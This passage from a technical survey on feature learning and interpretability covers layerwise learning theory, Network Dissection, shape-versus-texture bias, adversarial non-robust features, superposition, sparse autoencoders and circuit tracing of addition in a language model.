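3. Find the directions, or weighted combinations of features, whose squares are most strongly correlated with the label, positively or negatively. These are the table's leading eigenvectors. Keep a chosen number of them, along with the direction most correlated with the label itself.
4. Compute the features along these directions and discard everything else.
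5. Pass the result through a layer of random weights and a nonlinear function, which produces the features for the next layer.

After the last layer, an ordinary linear fit predicts the label y. If z is the list of current features, the table is the average of y·zzᵀ, and the first direction is the unit vector v that makes the average of y(v·z)² as far from 0 as possible.

For y = x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the table is:

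| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two leading directions are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A nonlinear layer can turn the first into the feature u. The sum ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) is 2 when the inputs match and 0 when they differ, so it equals 1 + u. But the method would drop x₃, because its row contains only zeros, and the second layer then could not find ux₃.

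The procedure approximates gradient descent, though it has no gradient steps, when the starting weights are tiny and those in each layer are much smaller than those in the layer before. Early in training, each neuron's weights then change at each step by approximately a fixed amount plus a multiple of the table times the current weights, so components along the leading directions grow fastest. If one component grows by 10% per step and another by 5%, after 50 steps the first will be 117 times its original size and the second 11 times. Steps 3 and 4 keep the fast-growing directions and drop the others.

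Depth can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Dandi and colleagues analysed artificial data with d inputs. The label depends on hidden features, which are quadratic functions of the inputs, and on a quadratic function of those features. Methods with fixed features need at least about d⁴ examples to beat guessing, while low-degree filtering needed about d²·⁵ in their experiments. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million.

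### The test on photographs

Dandi and colleagues also tried low-degree filtering on CIFAR-10, with the photographs sorted into animals and vehicles and training sets of 100 to 50,000 images. They compared it with gradient descent that trained one layer at a time, in both fully connected and convolutional networks. With little data and few training steps, low-degree filtering made fewer errors on test images. With enough training, layer-by-layer gradient descent did better, and gradient descent on all layers at once passed low-degree filtering sooner and with less data. The researchers scaled the step size by a formula instead of tuning it for each training set, so gradient descent might have done better with other settings.

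The method isn't meant to compete with ordinary training, so its features matter more here than its scores. In the first convolutional layer, the method produced a colour filter and several edge filters, much like those in trained networks. One feature responded to edges and contrasts in general when computed at a shallow depth, and to more specific patterns after further layers. So averages of labelled products can produce some of the familiar early filters without backpropagation.

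The team also measured how closely the main directions in a four-layer network's weights matched those chosen by filtering. When gradient descent trained one layer at a time, each layer's match improved while that layer was being trained. These clear stages disappeared when all the layers were trained together. The theory therefore describes layer-by-layer training better than the kind developers normally use.

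### Later layers change earlier ones

When all the layers train together, the later ones affect what the earlier ones learn. In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an image network, for 80 passes through the data, by which point its filters had stopped improving. They then trained all the layers for another 120 passes, and the first layer's filters improved again. They argue that training a layer alone pushes it to fit patterns that only later layers can represent properly, which distorts its features. Once the later layers fit those patterns, the early features can recover. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem through their second condition, which holds for the Random Hierarchy Model but may not hold for photographs.

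The follow-up paper *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of feedback to low-degree filtering. The new version first builds a network from the bottom up, then works back down from the top. For each layer, it looks for a lower feature and a response in the layer above whose product correlates most strongly with the label. This could recover the missing x₃ in the three-input example. Once the upper layer responds to u, the average of y·u·x₃ is 1, so the layer below can detect x₃.

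On the same task with animals and vehicles, networks with this correction were more accurate than uncorrected ones of the same width. The layers are still ordered from input to output, but their features don't have to form in that order. An early layer may learn a simple feature only after a later layer has a use for it.

### How abstraction grows with depth

Unlike these theories, *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, July 2026) measures how abstract a feature is, using a definition from neuroscience. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives a direction for shape, and doing the same with the blue ones gives another. The abstraction score α is the cosine similarity of these two directions. If α is 1, the network represents shape the same way for both colours, and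 a shape probe trained only on red objects should also work well on blue ones.

They calculated how α changes in linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. Such a network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has. Extra layers don't let it represent anything new, so any effect of depth must come from training.

With L hidden layers, the final score in the last hidden layer satisfies

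arctanh α = (arctanh αₓ + L · arctanh α_y) / (L + 1),

where αₓ is the abstraction of the raw inputs and α_y that of the target outputs. The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1. If αₓ is 0.2 and α_y is 0.9, one hidden layer gives 0.68, four give 0.84 and nine give 0.87. Within a network, arctanh α changes by the same amount at each layer, so the scores in the four-layer case are 0.43, 0.61, 0.75 and 0.84.

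In this theory, abstraction increases with depth only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. Labels that name each concept separately meet this condition easily, but next-token prediction may not, because its targets are noisier. The formula also can't produce the pattern found in language models, where the usefulness of layers rose and then fell with depth.

Yang and colleagues assume that the output weights are always the best possible for the current features, and that there are only two concepts, arranged symmetrically. Even so, small residual networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes matched the theory's main predictions. Abstraction rose from layer to layer in an eight-layer network, and deeper networks had higher final abstraction scores. Abstraction also rose through the layers of DINOv3, a large vision transformer, and was higher in a later visual area of macaque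 brains than in an earlier one. Nonlinear functions complicate the theory. With ReLU, the final score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, and in the very wide networks Yang and colleagues analysed, applying ReLU never raised a positive score.

*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that in linear networks trained on a set of classes, each layer reduces the spread within a class by a roughly constant factor and increases the separation between classes by a roughly constant amount. If each layer cut the spread to a tenth, three layers would cut it to a thousandth. The proof assumes that the training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other and that the weights have a particular structure. In experiments on photographs, the later layers of nonlinear networks behaved similarly,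 once the first few layers had made the classes separable.

### Networks that don't learn features

A network can fit its training data while its features hardly change. Researchers call this the lazy regime, and use "rich regime" for training that does change the features. Very wide networks and large starting weights can both lead to lazy training, according to *From Lazy to Rich* (2024).

A network with two weights shows why large starting weights have this effect. Suppose that for an input of 1, its hidden activation, or feature, is w₁, and its output is w₁w₂ minus the starting value of w₁w₂. The output begins at 0, and training has to raise it to 1. If both weights start at 10, they only need to reach about 10.05, since 10.05² is about 101, so the feature changes by half a percent. If both weights start at 0.1, they have to reach about 1.005, so the feature grows tenfold.

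Widening a network has a similar effect because the change in its output is spread over more weights, so each one moves very little. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) made training lazier by multiplying a network's output by a fixed number. The multiplier at which training became lazy was inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so a network 100 times wider needed a tenth of the multiplier.

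Lazy training removes the advantage of depth. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks this way on the Random Hierarchy Model, the number of examples needed again grew exponentially with input length, even though the layers matched the levels of the task. Their successful networks used μP, the scaling rules from the previous section, which keep features changing at any network width. Yang and colleagues found a milder effect in linear networks. With very small starting weights, abstraction came close to 1 at some point during training, while with very large starting weights it never rose above its final value.

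The tutorial *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) argues that the rich regime probably describes practical networks better, because they learn features. But practical networks don't start with the extremely small weights that low-degree filtering assumes, so they may fall somewhere between the two theories.

### From artificial data to photographs

The Random Hierarchy Model is much more regular than a photograph. Every feature has the same number of synonyms, the rules have no exceptions, and each part appears in a fixed place. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) added blank symbols at every level so that the parts could shift slightly without changing the class. Networks learned to ignore small shifts and swapped synonyms at the same training-set size. With one blank for every meaningful symbol, a convolutional network needed about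 four times as many examples as without blanks, regardless of the number of levels. For a network without shared filters, this factor doubled with each level.

Cagnetta and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how many images a network needs for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, the estimate is between 1,250 and about 34,000, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses, and going from 5 to 15 synonyms alone raises the estimate by a factor of 27. The estimate makes the explanation plausible for photographs but is too imprecise to be a strong test of it.

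## Do single neurons in image networks match parts that people recognise?

Unlike the artificial tasks in the previous section, photographs don't come with a list of known parts that researchers can check a network against. InceptionV1 does have wheel and window detectors, but neurons like these are the easiest to notice. To find out how typical they are, we need to test every neuron in a layer. As before, all the copies of one convolutional filter count as one neuron.

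### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared neurons with photographs in which people had labelled most of the pixels. The labels covered more than 1,000 concepts, including 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 47 textures and 11 colours. The procedure for each neuron is:

1. Run all the photographs through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
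2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its photograph and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept. Divide this by the number that are marked, labelled or both.
5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest score, and call it a detector if the score is above 0.04.

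A layer's total is the number of different concepts its neurons match, so ten dog detectors count once.

Suppose a neuron marks 800 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 1,000, and 300 are in both areas. The score is 300 / (800 + 1,000 − 300) = 0.2. The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass if they overlap by about 8%. But a good detector can score low, because step 2 limits how many pixels it can mark. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a neuron that marks 0.5% can't score above 0.1, even if every marked pixel is correct.

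Bau and his co-authors had human raters check the labels for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise types of place. For each neuron, the raters looked at 15 images with the regions that activated it most strongly highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The last two columns cover only the neurons that people could describe.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons people could describe | Human descriptions that a second group accepted | Automatic labels that raters accepted |
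|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Most of the matches in the first two layers were with colours and textures, while the fifth had more object and part detectors. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a similar order in a VGG network trained to recognise 365 types of scene. In its last convolutional layer, neurons matched 51 kinds of object and 22 parts. Two layers earlier, they matched 28 kinds of object and 25 parts, the most parts of any layer.

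This supports the layered picture, but the order appears across layers and not during training. In the 2017 study, neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer didn't start as texture detectors and later become object detectors.

One neuron in the scene network became an aeroplane detector, even though the network was trained without object labels. The neuron's overlap score was only 0.09, but a threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

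### Mixing the neurons

The 2017 study replaced a layer's neurons with mixtures of them to test whether any direction in the layer would match some concept. If so, single neurons would not be special.

Suppose one neuron detects dogs, with activation a, and another detects lamps, with activation b. We can rotate these activations by replacing them with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. Each new number depends on both dogs and lamps. No information is lost, because subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by √2 gives a, while adding them and dividing by √2 gives b. If we adjust the next layer's weights to do this, the network's answers stay exactly the same.

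Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer, replacing each neuron with a mixture of them all. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons did, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Training therefore tends to line up recognisable concepts with single neurons, although the network doesn't need this to be accurate. Because the mixtures still matched some concepts, a match alone is fairly weak evidence that a neuron is special.

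Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, slightly improved AlexNet's accuracy but greatly reduced the number of recognisable concepts its neurons matched. The researchers suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's features.

### Removing neurons

A neuron could respond to snow without affecting the network's answer. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes an earlier finding that removing neurons selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other neurons. The 2020 study instead set neurons to zero and measured how well the network could still tell each class from all the rest.

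For "ski resort", the four most important of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effect of removing different groups of neurons.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy on all 365 scene types (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
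| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 neurons almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but hardly affected its overall accuracy. The other scene types followed the same pattern. This helps explain why the earlier test, which used overall accuracy, could miss the role of selective neurons. Neurons that were important to many classes matched labelled concepts better than those important to one class or none.

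Bau and colleagues also changed neurons in networks that generate pictures. When they removed 20 "tree" neurons from a network that drew churches, more than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 "door" neurons could turn a window into a door but didn't put a door in the sky, so the neurons' effect depended on what else was in the picture.

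### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons don't match any concept. In a VGG network trained on ImageNet, 193 of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer had no match, according to *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter. Another 91 matched "dog", probably because ImageNet has so many categories for dog breeds.

A neuron that matches a recognisable part may also respond to unrelated features, in which case it is called polysemantic. The best-known example, which Olah and his co-authors found in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images generated for this neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, rather than a feature that cats and cars share. Networks may combine features in this way to represent more features than they have neurons, an idea known as superposition.

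It can be hard to tell whether a neuron is polysemantic or detects a single, more general feature. In a version of InceptionV1 trained on scenes, Bau and colleagues found one neuron that responded to horses and dogs, and another that responded to white oval objects and jet aircraft. The first might detect four-legged animals and the second a smooth, pale, elongated shape.

Network Dissection gives each neuron only its best label, which can hide mixed responses. The neuron that responds to both cats and cars could count as a clean match for "cat". The method also ignores negative totals, which can follow a pattern of their own. For example, one neuron in mixed4d has a high positive total for wheels and a negative total for things that seem to have eyes.

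### Can people predict what excites a neuron?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people understand a neuron without asking them to name what it detects. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated the neuron more. The example images were photographs in one version of the test and images generated by feature visualisation in the other.

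The researchers tested 767 randomly chosen neurons in nine networks, and 30 people judged each neuron. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, whichever network the neuron came from. None of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs did slightly worse, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Generated images helped less than photographs for every network. For most networks, a neuron's layer was a poor predictor of how easy the neuron was to understand.

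The score of 80% came from the easiest test, in which one new photograph was among the most activating in all of ImageNet and the other among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with generated examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned much less about a neuron's ordinary behaviour than about its strongest responses.

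One possible explanation is that a neuron responds to one thing at its highest activations and to another at moderate ones. The researchers found no separate cluster of very high activations, which is evidence against a sharp division between the two. The neuron could still be polysemantic, responding to different features over overlapping ranges of activation.

### Feature visualisations that mislead

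*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show almost anything. The method works because generated images look different from photographs at every stage of their generation.

Suppose F is the activation of a feather detector and D that of a doughnut detector. The researchers add a classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. Three more neurons then compute:

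- B = ReLU(D − kE)
- C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
- A = B + C

Here k is a large number, such as 100. If a photograph gives F = 8 and D = 3, then B = ReLU(3 − 100) = 0 and C = ReLU(8 − 0) = 8, so A behaves like the feather detector. For a generated image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Feature visualisation therefore produces a doughnut for a neuron that responds to feathers in every real photograph.

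Geirhos and his co-authors used this circuit to replace the visualisations of InceptionV1's whole last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a variation of the circuit, they made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. This matters if a regulator wants to use visualisations to inspect a company's model, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit.

The researchers therefore also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If a generated image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations from generated images were hardly more similar to those from matching photographs than the activations from photographs of unrelated objects were. The similarity rose only in the last third. This test covered visualisations of the output classes,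 so it doesn't directly apply to neurons in the middle of the network.

The input that activates a neuron most also may not show how the neuron responds to other inputs. For example, the functions x and x¹⁰ have the same minimum and maximum in the same places between x = 0 and x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is only about 0.35. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the minimum and maximum isn't enough to guarantee a correct prediction of even which one a new activation will be closer to.

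They recommend using feature visualisation to suggest ideas and other methods to confirm them. Olah's group did this for the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

### Texture instead of shape

A network can contain part detectors and still rely on other features to classify an image. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People called this image a cat, but a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

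The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for InceptionV1, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

This preference came largely from the training data. When the researchers repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. Training on both the original and repainted images, then fine-tuning on the originals, raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 76.7%.

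In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed that networks can classify ImageNet photographs well with little information about shape. Their networks, called BagNets, score each small patch of a photograph separately for every category and then average the scores. The patches' positions don't affect the result, so a photograph of five loose wheels could score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

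ImageNet photographs are usually 224 pixels wide when they enter a network. A BagNet using patches only 33 pixels wide had the correct category among its five best guesses 87.6% of the time. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

Some of the most useful patches showed recognisable parts of something other than the object being classified. The BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding up their catch. A neuron that detects fingers would easily pass Network Dissection, but nobody would expect it to be used to recognise a fish.

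Ordinary networks share this weakness to some degree. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of the images very hard to recognise. Deeper networks made more use of relationships between distant parts of an image.

### Newer tests of shape and texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the mixed images were an unfair test. The texture filled the background as well as the object and often included bits of shape. People also answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

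They weakened one kind of information at a time instead. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces while keeping most edges. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and networks kept. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a version trained on images with captions.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
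|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The older ResNet-50 did fairly well without texture but badly on the finer shuffle, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depended mainly on local shape. Better training reduced this dependence without changing the architecture. CLIP's results were closest to people's, but some other networks still did badly on the finer shuffle. The pieces in that test were about 37 pixels wide, larger than a BagNet's patches, so doing well on shuffled pieces is not evidence that a network uses an object's overall shape.

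Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the mixed images. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. People also often disagreed about which texture an image showed. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

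Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate, clearer images of shapes and textures, which raised these scores to 0.80 and 0.98. On average, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised 46% of the new shapes and 63% of the new textures. The shapes and textures came from different categories, so the gap doesn't prove a preference for texture, but the results do show that these networks can use both.

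Recent vision transformers also use shape to separate objects from their background. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), probes could still distinguish the two in several models after the researchers randomised the textures.

Networks that rely more on shape still don't recognise images the way people do. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) altered small photographs until their original texture was gone, while the targeted network continued to classify them correctly. At all but the smallest levels of change, a transformer that relies more on shape kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy than a second convolutional network did. The edges had survived better than the texture, which should have favoured the transformer.

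### Patterns that people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks use features that people can't see. An adversarial example is an image with a tiny, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Many researchers had treated these errors as flaws unrelated to the real features of images.

Suppose the correct label y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and f(x) is the strength of a feature in image x. Ilyas and his co-authors call the feature useful if the average of y·f(x) is above 0. It is robust if the average stays above 0 even when each image is altered by whichever allowed small change lowers y·f(x) the most.

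For example, a thousand particular pixels might each be 0.01 brighter than average in pictures of dogs and 0.01 darker in pictures of cats. Adding up the differences gives 10 for a dog and −10 for a cat, so a network can use the sum to tell them apart. But darkening each pixel in a dog picture by 0.02 changes the sum from 10 to −10, and a person wouldn't notice the difference.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the researchers built a training set whose labels all looked wrong:

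1. Take a photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose another category at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until a trained network classifies the photograph as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", though it still looks like a dog to people.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It could hardly have learned this from the visible objects, since the labels didn't match them. The network still reached 43.7% in a harder version, where every image in a category had the same wrong label and the visible features therefore consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

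This is a problem for the idea that we can explain a network entirely through parts that people recognise. It also affects feature visualisation. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the constraints that make visualisations look natural can hide features the network uses.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five kinds of medical image. Networks trained only on the invisible patterns beat chance on all five. Their accuracy was 59% on tissue samples (chance is 11%) and 82% on chest X-rays (chance is 50%).

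Training that discouraged use of the patterns lowered accuracy on tissue samples from 89% to 76%, but raised it from 25% to 46% when the researchers blurred or otherwise degraded the test images. Mouton and colleagues used only convolutional networks and images 32 pixels wide, so these numbers may not apply to current medical systems.

Not every adversarial example depends on a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a weakness specific to one set of weights. The relabelling experiment shows that some patterns people can't see are useful, but not that they cause every adversarial error.

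### Are single neurons and labelled concepts the right test?

A single neuron may be the wrong thing to examine, which could explain the evidence against a neat match. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) allows the unit of study to be a neuron, a whole feature map, a direction across many neurons or an item from a sparse autoencoder. The rotation test doesn't contradict this, because it showed only that random directions match fewer concepts than neurons do. Carefully chosen directions, like those that Gorton's autoencoder found for curves, could match more. Zimmermann and colleagues also acknowledge that their test assumes features lie in single neurons.

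This reply works well against the objection from polysemantic neurons. It works less well against the results on texture, patches and invisible patterns, because those experiments measured the whole network's outputs. Even if researchers found better directions, a pattern that people can't see still wouldn't be a part they recognise, such as a beak or a wheel.

Another reply is that lists of concepts are incomplete. Bau and colleagues point out that a neuron can detect something understandable and still score badly because nobody labelled it. Their list suited the first layer especially poorly, which helps explain why raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels there. A longer list would produce more matches, but it would also give each neuron more chances to match by accident.

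People can also understand a feature that has no common name. Few had a term for high-low frequency detectors before Olah's group described them, but a pattern of fine detail beside a smooth area is easy to understand. The participants in Zimmermann's test didn't need names either, and their score of 80% suggests that many unlabelled neurons are at least partly understandable.

People may even understand a little of what looks like noise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give each one. When given a set of labels to choose from, they did well above chance on most images.

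## Do features extracted from language models match human concepts?

Neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rarer in language models than in image networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers who study language models therefore look mainly for features that are directions across many neurons, and they need a method for finding those directions.

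### Three features in two numbers

The most popular explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, where a network fits in extra features by giving them overlapping directions. In the simplest case, a layer outputs only two numbers but must represent three features, A, B and C. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, spaced 120° from the others: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87).

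The layer adds the vectors of the active features. The next layer detects a feature by using that feature's vector as its weights, then applying a ReLU.

| Active features | Sum of arrows | Totals for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the readings are correct, because the ReLU removes the false readings of −0.5. When two are active, each one's reading is half what it should be, and when all three are active, every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only if the features are rarely active. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in about 1% of the cases where any is. If each is active half the time, this rises to 57%.

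In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training finds such arrangements. Their network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the strengths of the features, W holds their arrows and b is a list of biases. The biases matter when arrows are less than 90° apart. With five evenly spaced arrows, an active feature gives each of its neighbours a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes these false readings, but it also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

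Elhage and his co-authors trained the network to store five features of unequal importance in two numbers. When the features were often active, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU never did this. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leave room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. But the researchers warn that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

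Superposition also can't be the only cause of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a text with four equally common features, each followed by its own token, and a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network can do no better than give the other three tokens equal probability when the neuron is off, and its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the network always splits the probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training to reduce the loss therefore favors a neuron that responds to two features. After trying to build models whose neurons each respond to one feature, Bricken's team extracted features from ordinary models instead.

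### The sparse autoencoder

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton later used to find missing curve detectors in InceptionV1. It has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations x into a long list of feature activations f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which should be 0. The decoder multiplies each feature activation by that feature's direction d, a vector of length 1, and adds the results to a constant b:

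x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training makes the rebuilt activations x̂ close to the originals while using few features. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where the first part is the squared error and λ sets the penalty for using features.

The arrow B from the previous example shows why the penalty helps. A dictionary that contains B's direction can rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) with one feature at an activation of 1, so the penalty is λ. A dictionary with one direction pointing left and another pointing up can also rebuild it exactly, but it needs activations of 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty is 1.37λ. Training therefore favours the dictionary that contains B's direction, even though the program was not given that direction in advance.

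The penalty also makes activations too small. If λ is 0.1, the lowest loss comes from an activation of 0.95 instead of the correct 1. A newer design called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest feature activations for each input.

Bricken and his co-authors give three criteria for a good set of features. First, people should be able to describe which inputs activate each feature, and the description should hold across varied text. Second, turning a feature up or down should change the model's output in a way that fits the description. Third, the features together should account for a significant part of what the layer does.

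In 2023 they applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, using 8 billion examples of its activations. Their dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. Some features responded to DNA sequences or legal terms. In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers raised this feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature meets the first two criteria very well, but it is a single example that the researchers chose.

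### How one model adds 36 and 59

A list of features doesn't explain how a model uses them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for following a calculation from feature to feature. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a block of ordinary neurons. The researchers trained a replacement for these blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features.

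The researchers run the model on a text and hold its attention fixed, so that each feature's total is a sum of contributions from earlier features. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to a later feature adds 0.8 to that feature's total. They use these contributions to build a graph of which features activated which, then remove the weakest parts of the graph and group similar features by hand.

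Given the text "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. The graph shows the following steps:

1. Some features detect a number's last digit, such as "ends in 6" and "ends in 9". Others detect its rough size, such as "about 36" and "about 59".
2. Lookup features respond to combinations. One detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and another detects something near 36 plus something near 60.
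3. These activate features of the sum. The first leads to "ends in 5" and the second to "about 92".
4. Together, the sum features activate the answer, since 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The lookup features are necessary because one feature can't detect a sum directly. Suppose a feature is meant to detect sums of 5, and its total is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both positive, their combined total is positive too. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of their totals is also positive, and the feature responds to a sum of 4 or 6 as well. One ReLU neuron can't detect an edge whichever side is bright for a similar reason, and an intermediate layer solves both problems.

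The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, the path for the last digit weakened while the path for the rough size stayed mostly intact. The model output 98, as the circuit would if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have produced 92, but the model output 91. So the graph is right about the two paths but doesn't predict every answer.

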